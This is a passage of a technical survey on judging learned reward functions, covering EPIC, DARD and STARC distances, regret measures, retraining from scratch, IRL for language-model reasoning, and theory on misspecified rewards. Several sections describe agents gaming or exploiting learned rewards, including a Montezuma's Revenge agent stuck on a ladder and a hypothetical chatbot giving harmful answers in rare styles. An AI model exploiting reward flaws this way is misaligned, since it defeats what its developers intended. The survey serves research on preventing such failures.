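Suppose the robot in the hall can press a button, after which it is equally likely to be in either room. The first reward function gives 1 if the robot ends up in the hall and 0.1 if it ends up in the kitchen. The second swaps these values, and both give 0 for every other transition. Under any dynamics, both rank policies by how often they press the button in the hall. But shaping and rescaling cannot turn one into the other, so EPIC gives a distance of 0.74, about the same as for unrelated rewards. Skalse and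 colleagues use this kind of case to show that EPIC has no lower bound.

The example for the upper bound changes the payments to 101 in the hall and −99 in the kitchen for one reward, and to 99 and −101 for the other. Pressing is now worth 1 on average under the first and −1 under the second, so each reward's best policy is the other's worst. The two reward tables are nearly identical, however, and their EPIC distance is 0.01. Gleave and colleagues' theorem still holds because it bounds the loss relative to the size of the reward, which is around 100 here. Skalse and colleagues argue that the loss should be compared with how much there was to gain.

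The following table compares the three metrics, assuming that the robot is equally likely to be in either room after every step:

| How the two rewards differ | EPIC | DARD | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| By shaping or scale | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only on impossible moves | above 0 | usually 0 | 0 |
| Payments of 1 and 0.1, swapped | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 101 and −99, against 99 and −101 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

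The second row applies where some moves are impossible. The last two rows come from the button example, where DARD matches EPIC because the dynamics are as random as EPIC's sampling. Skalse and colleagues also construct a case in which DARD is above 0 for rewards that differ only on impossible moves, but they include those moves in the coverage distribution, whereas Wulfe and colleagues did not.

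The third row shows a fault in EPIC even by its own standard, since the two rewards agree under all dynamics. Whether the fourth row shows a fault depends partly on what the distance is for. Those two rewards disagree only if the chance of ending up in the hall is between 49.5% and 50.5%, so someone who doesn't know the dynamics has good reason to call them similar. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment, because in some environments actions make no difference. STARC avoids this problem by being specific to one environment, so someone who plans to use the reward elsewhere has to recompute the distance with the new dynamics.

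Skalse and colleagues compared the distances in randomly generated environments with 32 states and four actions, measuring regret for 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC metric described above. Adding up absolute differences instead of squares raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. These environments were small enough for exact calculation. On Reacher, where the researchers had to estimate the distance from samples, a shaped copy of the true reward scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, when the correct answer is 0. A random reward scored 1.38 and the negative of the true reward 1.71, so the order was right, but noise badly inflated the numbers.

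### Recent rivals and uses

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that STARC requires computing a policy's value, which can take nearly as much computation as training a policy. They focus on comparing rewards when transitions are missing from the data. For example, a ten-by-ten grid has 10,000 pairs of squares, but a robot that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of those moves. In an eight-state example where every shaped reward should have the same canonical value, EPIC's estimates had a standard deviation of 0 with complete data, 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. Their distance, SRRD, adds more averages to the canonical form so that shaping cancels over the observed transitions.

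They tested SRRD by using the rewards closest to a given reward to identify which agent had produced it, a task that doesn't require the true reward. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of environment and reward type. Its median advantage was 6.5 percentage points for hand-written rewards but only 1.7 for rewards inferred by IRL, which may differ in ways other than shaping. They did not test STARC.

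EPIC remains in common use. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) scores predicted rewards by their EPIC distance from the true ones. Because its rewards depend only on the state, the canonical step only centres and rescales them, so a plain correlation is enough. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports lower EPIC distances after fine-tuning as evidence that the reward itself improved. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) trains a reward model to minimise EPIC distance. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) instead checks whether the learned and true rewards rank a varied set of trajectories in the same order.

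The newest test of whether EPIC predicts performance is discouraging. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines rewards that language models wrote and revised for 14 simulated control tasks. On the ten robot-arm tasks, these rewards had an EPIC distance of about 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmark's own reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On the other four tasks, the distance was 0.3 to 0.45, compared with 0.74 for random rewards. But among the written rewards, distance had almost no rank correlation with benchmark score (−0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on the other four).

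This is consistent with the regret bound, which concerns optimal policies and very small distances. Policies trained for a limited time can do better on a reward that is easier to learn from, even if it is further from the benchmark's reward. The researchers also computed the distances only on transitions from a competent policy, the kind of coverage that failed to reveal the mirage. Together with the maze results, the test suggests that EPIC can be used to distinguish a reasonable reward from a useless one, but is not a reliable way to choose between reasonable ones.

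### The need for a true reward

EPIC, DARD and STARC all evaluate a learned reward by comparing it with the true reward, and anyone who had the true reward would have little reason to learn another. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, therefore recommends these distances for datasets that come with true rewards. Gleave and colleagues answer that the distances are useful for testing methods. A researcher can hide a known reward, see how closely each method recovers it, and then use the best method where the reward is unknown. This assumes the method will do as well on real people as on the benchmark's demonstrators, who are often simulated and follow the assumed model of choice exactly.

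Gleave and colleagues suggest two ways to go further. The first is to learn a stand-in for the true reward from a large set of human data. Distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.10 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.15 of the stand-in, the learned reward is within 0.25 of the true reward. Someone still has to establish the 0.10 figure. The second way is to compare rewards learned by different methods or from different data, on the grounds that a result several methods agree on is more likely to be correct. That argument is weaker when the methods share an assumption, because if they all use the same wrong discount factor, for example, their rewards can be close to one another and far from the true one.

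## Judging a reward by the policy trained on it

Researchers more often test a learned reward by training a policy on it and scoring that policy than by computing a distance such as EPIC. They can score the policy with the true reward, which they know in most simulations, or by checking a task outcome, such as whether the robot reached its goal.

### Regret, inverse learning error and normalised return

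Write J(π) for the expected true return of a policy π. Let π\* be the best policy, π_E the demonstrator's and π̂ the induced policy. V_E(s) and V̂(s) are the true returns that the demonstrator and the induced policy expect from state s. Three measures are common:

regret = J(π\*) − J(π̂)

inverse learning error = ( Σₛ | V_E(s) − V̂(s) |ᵖ )^(1/p)

normalised return = ( J(π̂) − J(π_random) ) / ( J(π_E) − J(π_random) )

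Suppose a delivery robot starts at the front or back door of a building with equal chance, and the true returns are:

| Policy | From the front door | From the back door | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Demonstrator | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Induced | 10 | 7 | 8.5 |
| Random | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The induced policy has a regret of 1.5 and a normalised return of 6.5/7 = 0.93. Its inverse learning error over the two doors, with p = 1, is |8 − 10| + |10 − 7| = 5. Of this, 2 comes from the front door, where the robot does better than the demonstrator, so the measure is sensible only if the demonstrator is close to optimal.

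Arora and Doshi recommend inverse learning error over counting the states in which two policies choose the same action. A delivery robot that copies the demonstrator at 99 junctions but drives down the stairs at the hundredth matches the demonstrator's policy 99% of the time, yet never completes a delivery. Two policies can also differ in many states and both be optimal, in which case the inverse learning error is zero.

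Some researchers report the plain ratio of two returns, which is 8.5/9 = 0.94 for the delivery robot. If every run also earned a fixed bonus of 91, the ratio would rise to 0.995 even though the robot's behaviour hadn't changed. The normalised return would still be 0.93, because subtracting the random policy's return removes the bonus.

### Agreement between reward weights

When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, researchers can compare the learned weights ŵ with the true weights w directly. The usual measure is alignment, the cosine of the angle between them:

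alignment = (ŵ · w) / (‖ŵ‖ ‖w‖)

*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık et al., 2021) used both alignment and relative reward. Relative reward is the true reward of the path planned with the learned weights, divided by the true reward of the path planned with the true weights. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023), a review of measures in human–robot interaction, shows that the two measures can conflict. In its example, a vehicle plans a curved path to a goal, and its user cares equally about a short path and a smooth one, with weights (0.5, 0.5).

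| Learned weights | Alignment | Regret, first goal | Regret, second goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

Alignment does not distinguish the two estimates, although one has more than six times the regret of the other at the first goal. Their order by regret reverses at the second goal, so regret in one task does not reliably predict regret in another either.

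They also prove that both kinds of measure can fail completely. For any alignment below 1, however close, the loss of true reward has no upper limit. Suppose the true penalties for length and jerkiness are both 1 per unit, and the learned penalties are 1 and 0.99, which gives an alignment of 0.99999. One path has length 2,000 and no jerkiness, and another has length 1,000 and jerkiness 1,005. Their true total penalties are 2,000 and 2,005, but their learned totals are 2,000 and about 1,995, so the robot takes the worse path and loses 5. If every feature were a thousand times larger, it would lose 5,000. That is still only a quarter of one per cent of the total penalty, so this theorem is less alarming than it sounds. They also show that even if an estimate does nearly as well as the true weights in the training task, there are test tasks where its relative reward is arbitrarily close to zero.

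To see how often this matters, Wilde and Alonso-Mora drew 100 random weight vectors for each of three robot tasks and treated each vector as an estimate of each of the others. They repeated this with 40 random seeds. The table gives average correlations.

| Task | Alignment with relative reward | Relative reward in training with relative reward in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.41 | 0.44 |
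| Driving | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Serving drinks | 0.45 | 0.80 |

In some navigation tasks, estimates with an alignment of about 0.95 had a normalised relative reward below 0.25. In others, nearly any estimate with an alignment above 0.5 was close to optimal. The estimates in these experiments were random vectors, not learned ones. A real learning algorithm would probably produce estimates closer to the truth, so the correlations may not carry over to learned rewards. Wilde and Alonso-Mora advise measuring reward in several test environments, perhaps chosen to be as difficult as possible for the learned weights.

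### Blaming the reward or the optimiser

The main objection to judging a reward by its induced policy is that the result also depends on the training. Gleave and colleagues describe two errors. A false negative occurs when the reward is good but the learning algorithm fails to optimise it. A false positive occurs when the policy behaves well only because the reward's flaws don't affect behaviour in the test environment. In the go-or-stay example, an agent trained on the wrong reward has zero regret at even odds and a regret of 1.2 when "go" always leads to X.

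*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) likewise points out that a failed run often leaves it unclear whether the reward or the algorithm is at fault. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that how good a reward appears can depend on the algorithm, the size and design of the network, the amount of computation and many other settings.

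*GRACE* (2025) uses a language model to write reward functions as code from demonstrations. Its experiments show how a false negative can arise. Agents trained on these rewards occasionally failed to learn the task, but they learned faster and did much better when the language model added shaping terms that rewarded progress along the way.

The reply to the objection is that a reward is only useful if someone can train a good policy on it. A team that has already chosen its algorithm and environment needs to know how well that combination works, and the induced policy's return tells them. For conclusions about the reward itself, the experiment needs controls:

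- Train on the true reward with the same algorithm and settings. If that policy fails too, the learned reward may not be the problem.
- Repeat the training with several random seeds and more than one algorithm. In Dong and colleagues' tests, Seg-Match rewards matched the true reward with one learner and fell nine points short with another.
- In small problems, calculate the optimal policy exactly, which removes the learning algorithm from the comparison.
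- Test in several environments, including ones with different dynamics.
- Compare the demonstrator's return with the new policy's under the learned reward. If the demonstrator's is higher, the algorithm has missed behaviour that the reward favours. If the new policy's is higher but its true return is low, the reward is at fault.

A single success rate can also hide a new kind of failure. *CriticHack* (2026) studied rewards learned from images and found that training could raise a robot's success rate while making it act on the wrong object more often, both in simulation and on a physical robot. Most early failures made little progress and scored poorly. Acting on the wrong object looked like progress, so training replaced the early failures with both successes and wrong-object errors.

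### Retraining from scratch

Many methods train a policy and a reward together. The policy learns from a sequence of changing rewards, so a new policy trained only on the final reward may not learn the same behaviour. A stricter test than evaluating the original policy is to freeze the learned reward and train a new, randomly initialised policy on it, which is called retraining from scratch.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied how far the results of the two tests can differ. They learned rewards from preferences rather than demonstrations. A policy called the sampler produced short clips of behaviour, and a simulated judge picked the better of two clips, with occasional mistakes. The reward model was trained on these choices, the sampler was trained on the updated reward, and the cycle repeated. They then froze the reward and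 trained new policies, called relearners, on it.

On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, they kept the number of comparisons at 2,000 and varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. For each setting they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each. More sampler training raised the sampler's true return but lowered the relearners', so choosing a setting by the sampler's return alone would have selected the worst rewards for training new policies.

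McKinney and colleagues suggest that a well-trained sampler produces mostly good clips. With 8 million steps, the comparisons came almost entirely from high-reward behaviour, while with 1 million they covered the whole range. In the 8-million-step case, the reward model therefore learned to distinguish good running from slightly better running, but had few examples of the clumsy movements a new policy starts with. McKinney and colleagues did not test this hypothesis by changing the mix of clips directly.

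A second experiment showed how the design of the reward model matters. The agent earned reward for staying in the inner half of a 20-by-20 grid, which was divided by a wall with a narrow gap. The sampler seldom entered the outer half, so the reward model had little information about it and sometimes gave squares there very high rewards by accident. Across 20 seeds, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. McKinney and colleagues calculated the relearners' policies exactly, so the learning algorithm could not have caused these differences.

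They then averaged the outputs of five reward networks, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons. Every relearner now did at least as well as its sampler, and the samplers' performance barely changed. An accidental reward in one network is unlikely to appear in the other four, so averaging shrinks it. Suppose one network gives an outside square 20, the others give it 0, and all five give the best inside square 10. The outside square then averages 4, less than the inside square's 10, so the optimal policy stays inside.

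The HalfCheetah effect did not appear in a simpler 10-by-10 grid. There, longer sampler training increased the EPIC distance from the true reward but did not noticeably harm the relearners. McKinney and colleagues tried ensembles only in the divided grid, and they warn that remedies found in such small experiments may not work in larger ones.

The policy trained alongside a reward can also perform worse than a new policy trained on that reward afterwards. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, a 2026 study of Arctic shipping, the original policy reached its destination in 4.2% of episodes, while a new policy trained on the same frozen reward did so in 59.2%. For the simulated ant, policies retrained on Ni and colleagues' maximum-entropy rewards also did better than the originals.

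The result also depends on how long the new policy trains. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests new policies on hand-written rewards corrected by a learned term. Retraining with new seeds gave near-optimal results across simulations of traffic control, blood-glucose monitoring and pandemic policy, but the glucose policy got worse with much longer training. The paper recommends training for the same number of steps as in the repair, which implies that the reward is safe to optimise only up to a point.

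### Learning a reward without a policy in the loop

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids training a policy alongside the reward, so the natural way to test the reward is to train a new policy on it. The method starts with a diffusion policy, a network that imitates the demonstrator by turning random noise into an action in small steps. The network thereby learns which way to adjust an action to make it more typical of the demonstrator.

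For a maximum-entropy demonstrator with temperature ε, compared with a uniformly random one,

log π(a | s) = ( Q(s, a) − V(s) ) / ε

where the action value Q(s, a) and the state value V(s) both include the entropy bonus. V(s) doesn't depend on the action, so the direction that makes an action more typical is also the direction in which Q increases. The method has three stages:

1. Fit a function Q whose slope matches the diffusion policy's adjustments, and calculate V from it.
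2. Choose an offset b(s) for each state, since adding b(s) to every action's value leaves the slopes unchanged.
3. Fit a reward network to r = Q(s, a) − γV(s′).

Adding b(s) to both Q and V changes the reward by b(s) − γb(s′), which is potential shaping with Φ = −b, so the demonstrations cannot determine b. Chen and colleagues choose the offset that keeps the implied rewards small and sets the value to zero where runs end. Removing the offset made results worse on every task they tried. Since shaping alone would not change the best policy, the offset probably helps by correcting these final values and making the reward easier to learn.

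They used a standard algorithm to train a new policy on each recovered reward, and averaged the results over five runs. In the PointMaze tasks, a ball has to reach a goal in a maze. The correlations are between the learned and true rewards on the same states and actions. The last two columns give running times in hours.

| Maze | Success rate | Linear correlation | Rank correlation | Loop-free IRL | Fastest other method |
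|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 1.38 |
| Medium | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 2.65 |
| Large | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 1.80 | 3.05 |

The large maze has the highest linear correlation and the lowest success rate. It may be harder to learn because a new policy has further to go before it first reaches the goal. Training a policy on the true reward would help to test this explanation, but the baselines are all other methods of learning from demonstrations.

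In Franka Kitchen, a simulated robot arm performs four household subtasks, and the score is the average number it completes. From 19 demonstrations, the loop-free reward had a correlation of 0.67 with the true reward, compared with 0.63 for the best competing method, and took 1.87 hours to learn instead of 3.33. Chen and colleagues describe the policies trained on it as the best or nearly the best in most maze and kitchen settings. The time saved is the clearer advantage, although anyone who wants a policy must still train one afterwards.

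The success rates also depend on tuning. One setting controls how much higher Q must be for a demonstrated action than for a slightly altered one. Halving or doubling it reduced success in the U-shaped maze from 0.98 to 0.57 or 0.61. As with Dong and colleagues' tuning, someone who had only demonstrations could not find the right value by comparing success rates.

Another choice is the reference policy, which describes how the demonstrator would act without any reward. Chen and colleagues compared a uniform reference with a bell-curve one on three simulated bodies. As a fraction of the expert's return, the results were:

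| Reference policy | Swimmer | Walker2d | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Bell curve | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

Neither choice is better throughout, and demonstrations alone cannot separate an unknown reference policy from the reward.

### Rewards for reasoning from worked solutions

Language models can be checked on their task in a different way, because many questions have a known answer. The usual way to learn from worked solutions is supervised fine-tuning, a form of behavioural cloning that trains the model to predict an expert's text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) instead learn a reward from the solutions and train the model on it.

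Fanconi and colleagues adapt adversarial IRL. A classifier estimates the probability D that each token belongs to good reasoning, and the token's reward is log D − log(1 − D). If the classifier only had to separate expert solutions from the model's, it could rely on writing style. They therefore also count the model's own solutions as good when they reach the same answer as the expert. The bad examples are solutions with a different answer and expert solutions with errors inserted.

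In separate runs, the model received the reward only at the last token, at every fifteenth token or at every token. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly on GSM8K (school arithmetic), MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) and MedReason (medicine). The last column shows results for a model trained on a reward for correct answers.

| Test and model | Fine-tuning | Last token | Every 15th | Every token | Correct answers |
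|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
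| MedReason, Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 71.8 |

The last-token reward beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine cases. The improvement on arithmetic was about 14 to 16 points. On the other two tests, no version gained more than 2.5 points, about the margin of error. Rewarding correct answers directly did best every time.

When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on MMLU-Pro, the learned reward sometimes rose, or the classifier's accuracy fell towards 50%, without a lasting improvement on held-out questions. Classifier accuracy near 50% could therefore mean that the reward had stopped tracking correct reasoning, rather than that the policy had matched the expert. The problem was more common with denser rewards, and Fanconi and colleagues attribute it to the classifier's mistakes on individual tokens, which make the reward noisy.

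A reward that is a poor training target can still be useful for choosing between answers. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B fell to 38.4% after training on the every-token reward. Using the same reward to pick the best of 16 attempts raised the score to 55.7%, still well below fine-tuning. Picking helped in 26 of 27 combinations of model, test and reward. It exploits the reward's mistakes less than training does, because the model can't adapt its answers to them.

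The method learns from demonstrations without a separate answer checker, but matching the expert's final answer has much the same effect when the expert is right. With a smaller model on GSM8K, accuracy was 31% without this matching and 56% with it. For every method, the team also used correct answers to select the version of the model that did best on validation questions. The results are therefore weaker evidence about tasks where nobody can compare final answers. They also don't show whether the final reward could train a new model from scratch, because the policy and the classifier were trained together.

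### Dense rewards read off from fine-tuning

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, argue that supervised fine-tuning already learns a reward for every token. Treat the text so far as the state s, the next token as the action a, and the extended text as s′. With no discounting and a temperature of 1, a maximum-entropy policy satisfies

log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) and Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

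Substituting one into the other gives

log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

The log-probability of a token is therefore its reward plus potential shaping with Φ = V. Rawat and Rust object that such a reward fails when the dynamics change. This matters less for text, because adding a token always has the same effect. But the reward contains only what the fine-tuned model has learned about the expert's text.

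Log-probabilities are never positive, so adding them up favours short answers. Ten tokens at −0.5 each total −5, while a hundred more predictable tokens at −0.2 total −20. Li and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the log-probability from a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

r̂(s, a) = log π_final(a | s) − log π_half(a | s)

A token whose probability rose from 0.3 to 0.6 in the second half of fine-tuning has a reward of log 2 = 0.69. Subtracting the halfway model's log-probabilities changes the objective, because they are a shaped version of a different reward. The difference between the final and halfway log-probabilities is therefore no longer equivalent to r.

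An improvement of m in the total learned reward r̂ provably improves the true return by at least m − 2Hδ, where H is the maximum length of an answer and δ is the largest error in any token's reward. For answers of up to 500 tokens and a largest error of 0.01, total r̂ must improve by more than 10 before the theorem guarantees any improvement in the true return.

The experiments used 100,000 demonstrations and four models not yet trained to follow instructions. After fine-tuning, each model trained further on r̂ with the same prompts. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers from before and after this further training. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, where 50% means no improvement. SPIN and GSIL are earlier methods that also use only demonstrations and the model's own answers. The whole-answer version gives the total of r̂ at the end of the answer instead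 of token by token.

| Model | SPIN | GSIL | Whole-answer reward | Token reward | Token reward, no halfway model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.2 | 58.1 | 57.9 | 60.6 | 49.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.5 | 56.2 | 55.9 | 57.3 | 46.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.3 | 59.2 | 46.6 | 61.0 | 44.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.6 | 60.3 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.6 |

Subtracting the halfway model made the largest difference. Without the subtraction, further training gave no real improvement over fine-tuning, even though the theory supports that version most directly. Rewarding each token separately added only one to three points on three of the models, but 14 on Mistral.

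These policies started from the fine-tuned model that defined the reward, and training penalized them for moving away from it. The experiment therefore shows that the reward can improve the model it came from, but does not show whether it can train a different model.

More recent work learns rewards that people can inspect. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) learn an explicit reward over a small set of features of each response. This reward improved results both when they used it to choose between answers and when they trained on it, whether or not the model had first been fine-tuned.

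*IR³* (2026) comes closer to a retraining test. It reconstructs the reward behind a language model trained with reinforcement learning (RL), then trains a new policy on that reward from the same starting model. The new policies achieved 96–99% of the RL-trained model's gain in true reward. GPT-4 preferred their answers to the RL-trained model's 45.8–49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference. Starting from the same model makes this easier than training a random network, because the new policy already behaves much like the model from which the reward was inferred.

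## Why a reward that fits the demonstrations can still produce the wrong behaviour

Anyone who trains an agent on a learned reward hopes that it will do what the demonstrator intended. This hope rests on an argument with four steps:

1. The learned reward explains the demonstrations.
2. It is therefore close to the true reward in the situations that the demonstrations cover.
3. The policy that optimises it stays in those situations.
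4. That policy therefore behaves as the demonstrator intended.

Any of the later steps can fail, and the last can fail even when the first three hold.

### A good fit to the wrong reward

Very different rewards can explain the same behaviour, so even a perfect fit does not show that the learned reward is close to the true one. People choose many things as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of someone who picks vegetables over ice cream, who may enjoy vegetables or may dislike them but want to be healthy.

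Their theory concerns rewards learned from comparisons between short clips of behaviour. Suppose people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state it ends in, but the learning algorithm models them as counting only the rewards. With unlimited comparisons of single steps that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so it scores states that lead to a reward as rewarding in themselves.

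Even a slight mix-up of this kind can lead to the worst possible behaviour. Suppose an agent must pass through a stepping stone, with reward −1, to reach a goal with reward 100. After each visit to the goal, it takes 100 steps on average to get back to the stepping stone. The intended policy earns 99 in 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. If the learned reward for the stepping stone is 1 instead of −1, staying there earns 1 per step, while continuing to the goal earns 101/102 = 0.99. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step.

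Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 case in which an agent trained on a learned reward played the video game Montezuma's Revenge. It climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there indefinitely.

### Small errors that add up

Suppose a robot stands beside a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, waiting gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.99. In each demonstration, a person either goes to the goal immediately, for a return of 1, or waits one step first, for a return of 0.99. The learned reward is correct except that it gives 0.02 for each step of waiting, which raises the return for waiting one step to 1.01.

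A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would go immediately in 50.25% of runs under the true reward and 49.75% under the learned one. Separating these rates by two standard errors would take about 40,000 demonstrations, so the learned reward fits any ordinary dataset very well.

Now let the robot wait for as long as it likes. Waiting forever is worth

0.02 + 0.02 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.99² + … = 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2

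A learned reward can be almost correct for every action in the demonstrations and still produce the wrong behaviour, because a robot can collect the same small error repeatedly. Suppose the true reward is 1 for reaching a goal and 0 for waiting, future rewards are discounted by 0.99 per step, and the learned reward differs only by a bonus of 0.02 for each step of waiting. Under the learned reward, waiting n steps and then going to the goal is worth 2 − 0.99ⁿ, which rises with n. The robot therefore waits forever and earns a true return of 0, even though waiting appears in the demonstrations. The bonus would be harmless if the learned reward for reaching the goal were 3, because the whole change would then be potential shaping, which leaves the optimal behaviour the same.

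A general bound shows how much damage such errors can do. Suppose the learned and true rewards differ by at most ε for every state and action. The true return J and learned return Ĵ of any policy then differ by at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ). If π\* is optimal for the true reward and π̂ for the learned one,

J(π\*) ≤ Ĵ(π\*) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ J(π̂) + 2ε/(1 − γ)

The middle inequality holds because no policy has a higher learned return than π̂. The regret is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ). *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a similar argument for agents that move between tasks with the same dynamics. If δ is the largest gap between two rewards and Δ the largest gap between their optimal action values, then Δ ≤ δ + γΔ, so Δ ≤ δ/(1 − γ).

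For the waiting robot, the bound is 2 × 0.02/0.01 = 4, which is no help because true returns run from 0 to 1 and regret therefore cannot exceed 1. The bound rules out complete failure only when ε is below 0.005, although the robot would go straight to the goal with any bonus below 0.01. However, no smaller bound holds for every problem. If one action has a true reward of 0.04 per step and another has 0, a learned reward of 0.02 for both can lead the agent to choose the second forever, with a regret of exactly 4.

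### Large errors in rare states

The bound above needs a limit on the largest error, but learning algorithms usually minimise an average over the data. Suppose one state makes up 0.1% of the data and the learned reward overrates it by 10. This adds 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 to the average error. But if the agent can stay in that state, it receives an extra 10 in learned reward per step, a discounted total of 1,000 at a discount factor of 0.99.

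The third step fails here because the policy moves to a state that the data barely cover. In proving their regret bound, Gleave and colleagues show that an average error in the reward changes a policy's return by at most K/(1 − γ) times that error. K is the factor by which some transitions are more frequent under the policy than in the data. In the rare state K is 1,000, so the limit is 1,000 × 0.01/0.01 = 1,000, and the agent's return changes by that full amount.

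No learning algorithm can remove this risk in the worst case. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that for every learner, there is some true reward for which regret is at least of order √(Cε), plus a term that shrinks with more data. Here ε is the average squared error of the best reward the learner can represent, and C measures how thinly the data cover the relevant behaviour. For the rare state, where the reward is wrong by 10, ε would be 0.001 × 10² = 0.1. With C = 1,000, √(Cε) is also 10.

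### When low error guarantees low regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, set out when a low average error in the learned reward ensures low regret. They call a data distribution D safe if every learned reward with an average error of at most ε under D leads to regret below L. They divide the error by the range of the true reward and the regret by the gap between the best and worst possible returns.

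Their first theorem is encouraging. If D gives every state and action some probability, then a small enough ε makes it safe. This condition is sufficient:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of r) × (smallest probability in D) × L

The range of J cannot exceed the range of r divided by 1 − γ, so the right-hand side is at most L/√2 times the smallest probability. If the rarest state-action pair makes up a millionth of the data and the regret must stay below 0.1, the error must be below 0.00000007. The formula is tight to within a factor of √2, so a better proof would not relax it much.

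The second result fixes ε and asks which data are unsafe. Suppose a bad policy, with a regret of at least L, uses only states and actions that together make up less than ε of the data. Then D is unsafe. The proof constructs a misleading reward:

- Wherever the bad policy never goes, set the learned reward equal to the true one.
- For every state and action that the bad policy uses, set the learned reward to the highest value of the true reward.

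The average error is below ε because the two rewards differ on less than ε of the data, and by no more than the full reward range. Under the learned reward, the bad policy receives the highest available reward at every step, so it is optimal. The learned reward never exceeds the true reward's maximum, so capping it there would not prevent the problem.

For a chatbot, the bad policy might give harmful answers in a style that rarely appears in the training data, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji. If there are 200 such styles and no two overlap, at least one must make up 0.5% of the data or less, however the developers collect it. Every possible dataset is therefore unsafe if the allowed error is 1%.

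Fluri and colleagues also derive an exact test for safety, a set of linear inequalities in D, but computing it requires the true reward. Their definition is strict, since a single misleading reward makes a dataset unsafe even if no real algorithm would learn it. In an online summary, Lukas Fluri says that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and that it is unclear how much these failures explain errors in practice. The failures resemble the accidental high rewards in McKinney and colleagues' divided grid.

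*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) constructs a case where learning a reward that only marks answers as good or bad, and then choosing the best answer under that reward, cannot guarantee a good answer to a new prompt. A method that also uses samples drawn at test time can provide that guarantee in the same case. The paper leaves open whether learning a graded reward would be enough.

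### Collecting data where the policy goes

One remedy is to make the learned reward accurate in more places, which repairs the second step. Villin and colleagues do this by choosing environments that target the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. This can require a lot of information, because the amount their proof needs before active choice begins grows with the fourth power of a run's length. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses several imperfect demonstrators instead. If the demonstrators together cover enough of the environment, and the researcher knows how far each is from optimal, their behaviour limits the error in the set of rewards that fit.

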